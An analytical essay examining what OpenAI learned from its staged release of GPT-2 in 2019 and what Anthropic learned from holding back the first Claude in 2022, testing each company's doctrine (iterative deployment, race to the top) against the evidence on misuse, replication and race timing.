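# What OpenAI and Anthropic concluded from withholding AI models: iterative deployment and the race to the top

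## Background: two withheld models, two doctrines, and how to test a lesson

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Early in its history, each company trained a model and then chose not to release it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it, in 2019, and Anthropic withheld the first version of Claude in 2022. Each has since cited this experience to support a general view about how to develop AI safely. OpenAI holds that releasing models step by step makes later ones safer. Anthropic holds that a careful company should compete with the strongest developers and draw them toward better safety practice. Both views also allow the company to keep building and selling stronger models, which its investors want anyway, so it is fair to ask whether commercial interest shaped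 these conclusions more than the evidence did.

### The companies, the models and the doctrines

OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained to predict the next word on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and abuse, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November.

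OpenAI calls its current doctrine iterative deployment. It holds that developers and society learn how to make the next system safe from successive releases to real users. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, and that its handling of GPT-2 reflected that view. The company now expects a long series of gradually stronger systems, each offering lessons for the next.

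Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned with six senior colleagues in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024). Anthropic had about fifty employees when it trained the first Claude in 2022, which it kept for internal safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and set off a rush of investment. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, and explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had by then narrowed. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

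In its doctrine, the race to the top, Anthropic argues that a careful company that also competes can lead rivals and lawmakers to adopt stronger safety practices. It also argues that safety researchers need to study frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The doctrine's main instrument is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023 and rewritten in February 2026. The RSP is a frontier safety policy, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

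Some of the same people took part in both episodes. Seven people signed the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, and three of them (Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who signed OpenAI's May 2019 update, joined them there. Dario Amodei says he led the development of GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. So the two cases are not independent. The people who held back Claude had already been through the argument over GPT-2, and they left OpenAI with a different doctrine from the one it later adopted.

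### What "release" meant in 2019 and in 2022

A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which are the values of its parameters. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither watch them do it nor take the copies back. The argument over GPT-2 was about whether OpenAI should publish the model's weights.

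By 2022 the companies with the strongest models mostly kept the weights on their own servers and let users send in text and get answers back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software call the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, and ChatGPT and Claude also reached the public without their weights. This lets the developer log what users do, refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this approach and explained its rationale. To keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while leaving safe uses open, the developer has to restrict how people use the system and also stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it.

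Limited access means that only chosen staff, testers or customers may use the model, usually with monitoring. A current example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected firms access in 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside researchers had only public models to work with, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). A developer can also give the weights themselves to a few partners, but it then has much less control, because nothing technical stops a recipient from passing them on. Such restrictions can fail quickly. In 2022, Stability AI first ran its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

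That example comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it is a schedule, in which the developer publishes a model in steps, for example smaller versions first, with time to study the effects in between. The steps may end at any level, and GPT-2's ended at downloadable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the many intermediate options make "open or closed" a false dichotomy. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that availability alone does not determine who can use a system, since people also need computing power and skill. The terms remain in use in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*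 (2026), which starts from the gradient and from structured access but would have regulators, rather than developers, administer the tiers.

Withholding is a developer's decision not to release a model it has already trained, either temporarily or permanently. It differs from pausing a model's training. What a company gives up or delays by withholding depends on the kind of release it had planned. In 2019 OpenAI put off publishing GPT-2's weights, a step it could not have undone. In 2022 Anthropic put off launching a hosted chatbot, which it could have shut down later, though that would not have reversed its competitors' reaction, which was what worried Amodei. The kind of release also affects what the company can learn. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, while one that has published the weights depends on what researchers and users report. Experience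 with a downloadable GPT-2 is therefore only indirect evidence about a hosted chatbot, and vice versa.

### Three claims inside one lesson

When a company says it learned something from withholding a model, it usually mixes claims about what happened, what the withholding caused, and which policy follows. Each needs a different kind of support.

Documents can settle most questions about what a company withheld, from whom, for how long, for what stated reasons, and what happened afterwards. Some accounts still differ. Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo reports that training finished that summer. OpenAI's plan for a staged release of GPT-2 came after its first announcement. In February the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release in May as a revision of the company's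 stance.

The effects of withholding are much harder to establish, because that requires knowing what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. Solaiman found that among language models released up to 2022, closed and limited access became more common after GPT-2, but this sequence doesn't establish the cause. OpenAI may have set an example, the later models may have been stronger and called for more care, or more large companies, which tend to keep their systems closed, may have entered the field. OpenAI called its 2019 decision an experiment, but it had no control group and can't be rerun with the full model published in February 2019. Researchers can instead look at similar models that other developers did publish, draw on testimony from people who made decisions at the time, and reason about mechanisms, but all of these methods leave room for argument.

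Even a secure causal claim does not settle policy. Choosing a policy also requires judging how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and whether a result from one model will hold for a far more capable one. OpenAI acknowledges the second difficulty, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". The same events can also support more than one policy. Six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI judged that staged release combined with sharing among partners was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". It now attributes its original refusal to publish to an outlook it has given up. The two statements are compatible, since the first praises releasing in stages and the second concerns the initial caution, but it would be hard to derive either from the events of 2019 alone.

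### Four tests for a lesson

A rationalization is a reason someone offers for a choice they made, or would have made, on other grounds. It can be hard to recognise, even for the person offering it, because they may believe it. Four tests, which concern timing, reversal, the nearest rival and cost, help to separate a rationalization from an inference.

Timing is the simplest to check. If the company held its conclusion before the evidence came in, the conclusion cannot have come from the episode, whatever the company says later. Charters, blog posts and interviews from before the event are better evidence of this than later recollections. Holding a view early is not a fault. A researcher who predicts a result and then gets it has better support than one who explains it afterwards, provided the prediction could have failed.

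Whether the prediction could have failed is the business of the reversal test: would the opposite outcome have changed the company's mind? Probability theory gives the reason for asking. Write H for the conclusion and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule then says how far E should move a reasonable person:

odds on H after seeing E = odds on H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

If E was about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company holds a model back for six months, releases it in steps, sees no misuse, and concludes that releasing in steps prevents misuse. If the conclusion is true, the chance of seeing no misuse might have been 95%. If the steps did nothing because the model was too weak to help criminals much, the chance might still have been 90%. Someone who gave the conclusion a 50% chance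 beforehand should now give it about 51%. And if the company would have responded to a wave of misuse by saying that releasing in steps had been wise, it would have kept its conclusion whatever happened. In that case, the company can't use either outcome as evidence for the conclusion.

It helps when a company says in advance what would change its course. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it wrote that it planned to publish the full GPT-2 within a few months, but that findings from a partner or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. The statement concerned one release and not a doctrine, but it has the right form because it names observations that somebody could look for.

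Each doctrine should be tested against its nearest rival, because companies tend to compare their policy with an extreme that few people defend. Few people dispute that wide release teaches a developer more than total secrecy does. The closer question is whether it teaches enough more than a longer period of limited access, which also puts a model in front of real users, though fewer of them. OpenAI lists similar options for future models whose risks become unacceptable: deploying them in constrained environments, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. One near rival to Anthropic's doctrine is to do the safety research on models somewhat behind the frontier. Anthropic grants that this could in principle be enough but denies that it is enough in practice. Another is to build frontier models and keep them in few hands for longer, as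 Anthropic did for a while with the first Claude. Evidence favours a doctrine over such a rival only where the two imply different outcomes.

The cost test is whether a company follows its conclusion when doing so is expensive. It rests on the idea of a costly signal, an act that shows intent credibly because it would be expensive for someone without that intent. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety saw the withholding of Claude this way, as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim. The cost has to be a net cost, however, and a reputation for caution is valuable to a company that recruits researchers and sells to wary customers. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei pledged that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Making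 such a pledge is cheaper than acting on it, so it becomes evidence when keeping it costs money. OpenAI describes something it has already done. In an essay covered in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a real competitive cost, though the estimate of that cost is its own.

Timing and cost mostly bear on whether a company reasons in good faith. Reversal and the nearest rival bear on whether the evidence supports its conclusion. These two questions can have different answers, because people make sacrifices for false beliefs and a company may reach a true conclusion for bad reasons.

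A conclusion that serves the company holding it can still be true. A drug maker profits from saying that its drug works, but some drugs do work, and a well-run trial shows which. The company's interest is a reason to give its word less weight and to rely more on evidence that outsiders can check, but it does not make the opposite conclusion more likely. A selection effect can also favor such conclusions without any dishonesty. Someone who decides that nobody should build frontier models has little reason to found or stay at a company that builds them, so the doctrines that come out of such companies will nearly always let the company carry on. Anthropic concedes something close to this about its own forecast of rapid progress and large impacts from AI: "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

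Anthropic intends its doctrine and its commercial interest to overlap. Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". Anthropic gets rich if that bet pays off, so its wealth alone is not evidence against the doctrine. The wealth is also only weak evidence for the doctrine, because a company that cared only about revenue would have tried to get rich too.

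## GPT-2 in 2019: what the staged release showed

### From "not releasing" to "staged release"

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training text. The text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI reported that the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, and to impersonate others online.

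OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and did not claim that it could keep the capability out of the world. It hoped to limit how many groups would publish a copy at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI had predicted in its charter, released nearly a year earlier, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

The February post contains the plain statement "we are not releasing the trained model". The notes that accompanied the code sounded less final. "For now, we have only released a smaller (117M parameter) version", OpenAI wrote there. The term "staged release" arrived in the May update, along with a plan to share the larger models with selected partners. By November the company's main report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*,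 dated the staged process back to February. That is tidier than the documents from the time. OpenAI may well have had a later release in mind from the start, but it announced no stages and no conditions for moving between them. So 2019 was not quite a trial of a staged release planned in advance, because OpenAI worked out the plan as it went along, while critics complained and other groups built copies. (OpenAI's more recent account of the episode has in turn drawn an objection from Miles Brundage, who signed both of the 2019 posts.)

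These documents give different sizes for the same models because OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first. It acknowledged the error in later notes to the code.

| 2019 | Parameters (corrected) | Parameters (as first announced) | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
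| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

In May OpenAI said that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but substantially less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train something like it. OpenAI had more evidence to draw on for the two larger versions.

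### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger models. Cornell studied how readers judged the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. The agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise required partners to report every four weeks, send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and wait for its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms make sense for a model that might be dangerous, but they also gave OpenAI some control over research into its own product, though the partners did report some unwelcome results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access,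 so that auditors need not fear losing it for reporting something unflattering.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain first tested GPT-2's best output. They had it continue a real New York Times article, produced 20 versions with each model size, and kept the three or four most readable, as a propagandist choosing drafts by hand might. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper. Someone flooding the internet with text would not select drafts by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without that step.

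For that study OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and used a program to remove stray advertisements. Two hundred people per model, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The ratings, combined into a score out of 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the increase from 6.07 to 6.72 was statistically significant. Many readers complained that they could not follow a story's logic, and some called it fake news, but none of them suggested that a machine had written it. Others noticed mistakes but excused them because the story sounded plausible.

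OpenAI said in November that the small final step made it more inclined to release the full model. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a sample of 200 readers per model can easily miss a real difference, and Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more readers. The full model also got perfect marks from 19 readers, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Every reader saw a GPT-2 story that began with the same sentence, so the scores compare the models with each other but not with human writers. Judging each model against the last one released is also a problem, because if the steps are small enough, none of them will look risky, however far the developer has moved from where it started.

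The Middlebury group tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They further trained four versions of the model, one each on white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist writings, and anarchist writings. They then prompted each version with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The outputs used the vocabulary of their sources, and software that sorts documents by topic could separate them by ideology. This demonstrates that GPT-2 could produce propaganda on demand. The group did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anybody, or whether extremists already had enough of it.

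Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than the headline accuracies suggest. OpenAI's first detector, which counted words and pairs of words, correctly classified 88% of texts for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy on the largest model rose to 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from the 40 most likely candidates, which makes the text less varied. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The stronger detector it released in November reached about 95% on the full model.

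To see why, suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Solaiman and colleagues also found that the detector was less accurate on short texts and on texts generated with different settings from those in its training data.

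Detectors trained on a large model's output also worked well on text from smaller models, but the reverse was not true, so defenders needed text from the largest GPT-2. The May release had already included that text, with about 250,000 samples from each of the four models at each setting. These samples helped people build detectors without access to the full model, so the finding was a weaker argument for release than it first appeared.

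OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and by talking to security experts. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage of its announcement. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI found only a few explicit plans and no malicious code being shared, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could detect amateurs who talk in public but not governments or well-organised criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. A competent spammer running the 774-million-parameter version on a private computer would also have had no reason to mention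 it on a forum.

### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he would release his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI. He came to think that the field should get used to respecting safety concerns before a truly dangerous model appeared.

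Leahy's copy was also much worse than the original, as he explained in a follow-up post, *Addendum*. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to keep track of a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, so his restraint was mostly symbolic. His failure suggests that copying GPT-2 required more than the published paper and comparable hardware, although he believed the faults were easy to fix.

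Two master's students at Brown University replicated the full GPT-2 in August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how the pair, who had never worked on language modelling before, adapted the code of Grover, a similar model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They reconstructed the training text from Reddit links because OpenAI had not published its own. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. Their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most tests, and they published the weights.

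The Brown group argued that delaying release only works if a model is hard to replicate, and that GPT-2 evidently was not. They also held that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions but never succeeded. Solaiman and colleagues complained that OpenAI had mostly been unable to learn how other groups' replications were going.

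AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown model as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That was true by August 2019 but is less clear for February, because the students started from Grover's code, and Grover only appeared in May. OpenAI's delay seems to have kept the public from having a model of this size and quality for about six months. After that, it had little or no effect on access. In November OpenAI noted that others had released larger models since August, and said it had stuck to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last stage was a demonstration, since anyone who wanted such a model could already download one. Training a model of GPT-2's quality now costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026).

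### The argument over the decision

The day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the reaction of researchers in the field as largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate media hype. But some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) later reported.

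The charge of hype is hard to settle. The refusal brought OpenAI attention, and in July, before the third release, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. But a sincerely worried company would also have explained itself in public, and the press would have covered that too. If OpenAI was right about the source of the forum chatter, the attention to its warning also had the awkward effect of getting people to talk about misuse.

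Those who called GPT-2 nothing special were partly right, because it used a familiar design and most of its improvement came from more data and computing power. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, granted this but pointed to the LAMBADA benchmark, where the previous best perplexity was 99. GPT-2 lowered it to 8.6, which is a large gain however OpenAI achieved it. The potential for misuse depends on how good the text is and how little it costs to produce, and hardly at all on whether the method was new.

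Withholding the full model hurt research, but only to a limited extent. The Brown students had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its data, and Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, regretted that independent programmers could not build on the full model. They did build on the smaller ones. Solaiman and colleagues list a code-completion tool, writing assistants, a text adventure game and several chatbots. The people who lost most were probably those who needed the largest model and could not afford to train it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's concern, in the same report, about fairness to researchers with little computing power.

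Zelikman defended the delay by arguing that researchers should practise caution while little was at stake, so that they would have rules and habits ready for more dangerous models. His defence did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. He expected somebody to put a copy online within months, and he accepted that the governments and corporations with most to gain from misuse could build their own. This is a fair argument, since the delay held back access to only one model for a few months. It does badly on the reversal test, though, because the caution would have looked right whether or not misuse followed. It also overlooks that people may take the next warning less seriously if the first looks like a false alarm.

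OpenAI said that the language-software company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. Salesforce, by contrast, published its model CTRL with an analysis of the risks. The Grover team gave other researchers early access but concluded from its own experiments that releasing large generators helps defenders. The practice of considering misuse before publishing spread more clearly than the practice of withholding models, and other developers released larger models within the year. In 2023, Solaiman wrote that GPT-2's staged release had sparked debate but that some researchers still recommended the method.

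### Why OpenAI saw so little misuse

OpenAI may have been wrong about the danger. People produced spam, fake reviews and propaganda cheaply long before GPT-2, and the writing may never have been the hard part. Solaiman and colleagues lend this some support. Large platforms catch abuse mostly through signals such as internet addresses, timing and networks of linked accounts, and Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that better text does not hide these signals.

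A second possibility is that the delay prevented misuse. OpenAI wanted to give researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. Researchers did build detectors in those months. But the delay could have prevented misuse only if someone used the time to put a defence in place and that defence stopped or deterred an attack. The 2019 reports describe plenty of research but no such case. Solaiman and colleagues wrote only that they hoped the process had helped others to adapt.

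Or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. In November OpenAI still found it difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 without a person checking them, and some of the Cornell readers had lost track of the story. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

It matters a good deal which of these is right, because each implies something different about the next model. They also make different predictions about what happens when a developer publishes a model all at once:

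| If the explanation is that... | GPT-2 published in full in February 2019 | A much stronger model published in full |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was wrong about the danger | Little misuse | Little misuse |
| The delay worked | Noticeable misuse | Noticeable misuse |
| GPT-2 was too weak | Little misuse | Noticeable misuse |

The Brown model gives a rough idea of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 in February. It was about as good as the full GPT-2, and people who did not believe in waiting released it all at once in August for anyone to download. By November OpenAI had still seen no sign of serious misuse. This is weak evidence against the idea that the delay was preventing misuse, at least in its last few months, because the period was short, it followed six months of warnings and preparation, and OpenAI's monitoring would have missed a careful user.

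OpenAI could have measured how much its monitoring missed by planting GPT-2 text on a platform, with the platform's cooperation, and counting how much of it moderators or detectors noticed. If they had caught most of it, a finding of no misuse would have meant there was little or none. Platforms could also have published how many machine-written accounts they removed before and after each release, and whether they had changed their defences because of GPT-2. This would have been direct evidence of whether the delay worked.

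OpenAI could have tested whether GPT-2 was too weak to help with misuse by asking two groups to produce the same batch of fake reviews or phishing messages, one with the model and one without, and comparing the hours and skill each needed. If GPT-2 saved them little, its weakness would explain the lack of observed misuse. If it saved them a lot and real spammers still ignored it, OpenAI had probably misjudged what spammers want. Solaiman and colleagues named the time and expertise needed with and without a model as a key consideration in judging its potential for misuse, but they reported no such comparison for GPT-2.

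## Claude in 2022: what holding it back achieved

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic announced nothing when it held Claude back in 2022. Its accounts of the decision all date from after the launch of ChatGPT, when the company already knew how things had turned out, so they warrant some caution. But they agree on the main events, and the dates allow a rough check on how much the delay could have achieved.

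### The dates

Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo says it was the summer. Perrigo adds that ChatGPT followed "some three months later", which puts Amodei's decision to hold Claude back near the end of August. The two training dates could both be right if Anthropic trained the underlying language model in the spring and spent the summer turning it into a chatbot, but that is a guess. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had delayed the release by roughly six months. Claude was released in March 2023, so a six-month delay would have started in September 2022, which fits Perrigo's dates. If the model had been ready in May, the delay would have been about ten months.

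OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic wrote on 8 March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude, and it opened the model to customers more widely on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT's launch therefore splits the delay into two parts of about three months each. Before the launch, Anthropic could have been the first company to offer the public a chatbot of this quality. Anthropic lost customers by waiting after November, but that wait can't have postponed a race that had already begun.

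### Four explanations

Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026 on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, giving the fourth explanation in three years. The Singju Post published the transcript as *People by WTF* (2026).

| Account | Reason for holding Claude back | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | To use the model for safety research first | No claim |
| Amodei to Perrigo, 2024 | Fear of setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems | Probably "the right thing to do", but "not totally clear-cut" |
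| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, early 2025 | Doubts about the model's safety, and about starting a race | "Real commercial consequences", and a lasting effect on the company's culture |
| Amodei to Kamath (The Singju Post), February 2026 | Fear of an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely | The world "probably gained a few months", and Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" |

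Anthropic was already worried about a race in 2023, although the two sentences about Claude in its post from that year do not mention one. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic warns that rapid progress may trigger competitive races. It also explains that it keeps most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field, and cites Claude as an example of its caution in demonstrating what frontier models can do. The later accounts state the worry about a race explicitly.

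The estimates of cost and benefit are new, and so is Amodei's use of the story. In 2025 his interviewer put to him the cynic's view that Anthropic's mission is marketing, and in 2026 Kamath told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good. Both times Amodei answered with a list of things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, including the delay of Claude. That is a reasonable answer, but it also gives the company a stronger motive to remember the decision as expensive and effective than it had in 2023, when it mentioned Claude in passing.

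The stated reasons also imply different conditions for release. A company that doubts whether its model is safe should wait for test results, while one that fears starting a race can stop waiting once somebody else has started it. Anthropic's two explanations for eventually releasing Claude both concern its competitors. In 2023 the company wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and in 2026 Amodei said that it waited until someone else had launched. Fear of a race therefore explains the timing better than doubts about safety do. Anthropic probably used the time for research and testing, but wasn't waiting for the results. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do "until they're deployed to a million people", so in his view another few months of internal tests could not have fully shown what Claude could do.

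In 2026 Amodei also called the situation "a one-time overhang". He seems to have meant a gap between what several companies knew and what the public had seen, because he added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. NDTV took him to mean that Anthropic had a temporary edge over its competitors. A gap between companies and the public closes permanently the first time a company releases such a model to everyone. If he is right, the 2022 decision is a poor guide to later ones, because no company has since been able to keep the public from seeing that a capable chatbot is possible.

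### Whether news of Claude hastened ChatGPT

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to release a chatbot within weeks. Staff added a chat interface to GPT-3.5, which the company already had. If this is right, news of Claude helped bring about the launch Anthropic was trying not to provoke.

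The evidence for this is decent but comes from one line of reporting. Hao and Warzel drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. These employees were in a position to know, but they spoke during a dispute over whether OpenAI had put speed ahead of safety, and some of them had taken sides. Hao's later book about the company, *Empire of AI* (2025), tells a similar story, but it is not separate confirmation because her research for it had informed the article (Willison, 2023).

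According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some OpenAI staff doubted that ChatGPT was ready, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, went ahead because he wanted to beat competitors and see how people would use it. These motives are hard to separate, since a company that believes in learning from release will want to release whether or not a rival is close behind.

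A stronger version of the story, which is only a rumour, is that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because its employees had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. People suggested this in online discussions of Anthropic's March 2023 post, and one of them put the probability at about 30%. Amodei's remark that a couple of other companies "could see the power of the models" doesn't clearly support the rumour, because he may well have meant that those companies had strong models of their own. He also has first-hand knowledge only of Anthropic's reasons, not OpenAI's.

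It seems likely that rumours about Anthropic's chatbot affected when OpenAI launched its own, but much less likely that OpenAI would have stayed out of the market without them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the public would probably have had a strong OpenAI model to talk to by that spring anyway.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google had been holding back a chatbot for longer than Anthropic had. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 and described it in a research paper in January 2022. Most people who had heard of LaMDA by that summer knew of it because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed it was sentient. Google let outsiders try only a few narrow demonstrations. It had commercial reasons to be careful. A chatbot that made things up would embarrass a company people rely on for facts, and one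 that answered questions well might reduce the number of searches Google could sell advertising against.

ChatGPT led both Google and Anthropic to stop waiting within four months of its launch, though they had held back for different reasons and lengths of time. Google opened Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA, on 21 March 2023, a week after Anthropic opened Claude. This supports Amodei's belief that one prominent launch would set off others. It also shows that one company's restraint can achieve little when several are able to launch, because the public gets the product as soon as any of them releases it.

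Some arithmetic with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose that *n* companies have a working chatbot, and that each has the same probability *p* of launching it in any given month, whatever the others do. The average wait for the first launch is then

average wait in months = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If three companies each have a 10% chance of launching in any month, the average wait for the first launch is about 3.7 months. If one of them resolves never to go first, the wait rises to about 5.3 months, a gain of roughly a month and a half. With six companies, the same resolution adds only about nine days. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the companies decide independently. If Hao and Warzel are right, a company that builds a chatbot but doesn't release it makes a nervous rival more likely to launch, which could cancel the added delay altogether.

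### How many months

Amodei's "few months" comes from comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude. Whether rumours hastened ChatGPT doesn't affect that comparison, because the race's actual start date, 30 November, already reflects any effect they had. Their effect would matter if we compared what happened with a world in which Anthropic never trained Claude.

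| What Anthropic might have done instead | Assumptions | Effect of what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Released Claude at once | Claude was ready at the end of August 2022, and its launch would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT's | Gained 3 months |
| Released Claude at once | Claude was ready at the end of May 2022, with the same rush | Gained 6 months |
| Released Claude after preparing a public service | Claude was ready at the end of August, preparation took two months, and the launch had an even chance of setting off the rush | Gained about two weeks on average |
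| Never trained Claude | Rumours about Claude brought the rush forward, by anything from a few weeks to the three and a half months between ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Lost a few weeks to 3.5 months |

The six-month figure is probably too high, because it depends on the earlier of the two training dates and on a company of about fifty people launching a product worldwide the moment training ended. The two-week figure may be too low, since the chance of a rush could have been well above 50%. But OpenAI was already known to many people for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, and it had Microsoft's computers to run ChatGPT on when large numbers of people began using it. A chatbot from a company that few had heard of might have impressed only researchers. One to three months seems about right if Claude would have had the effect that Amodei feared, and close to zero if it wouldn't.

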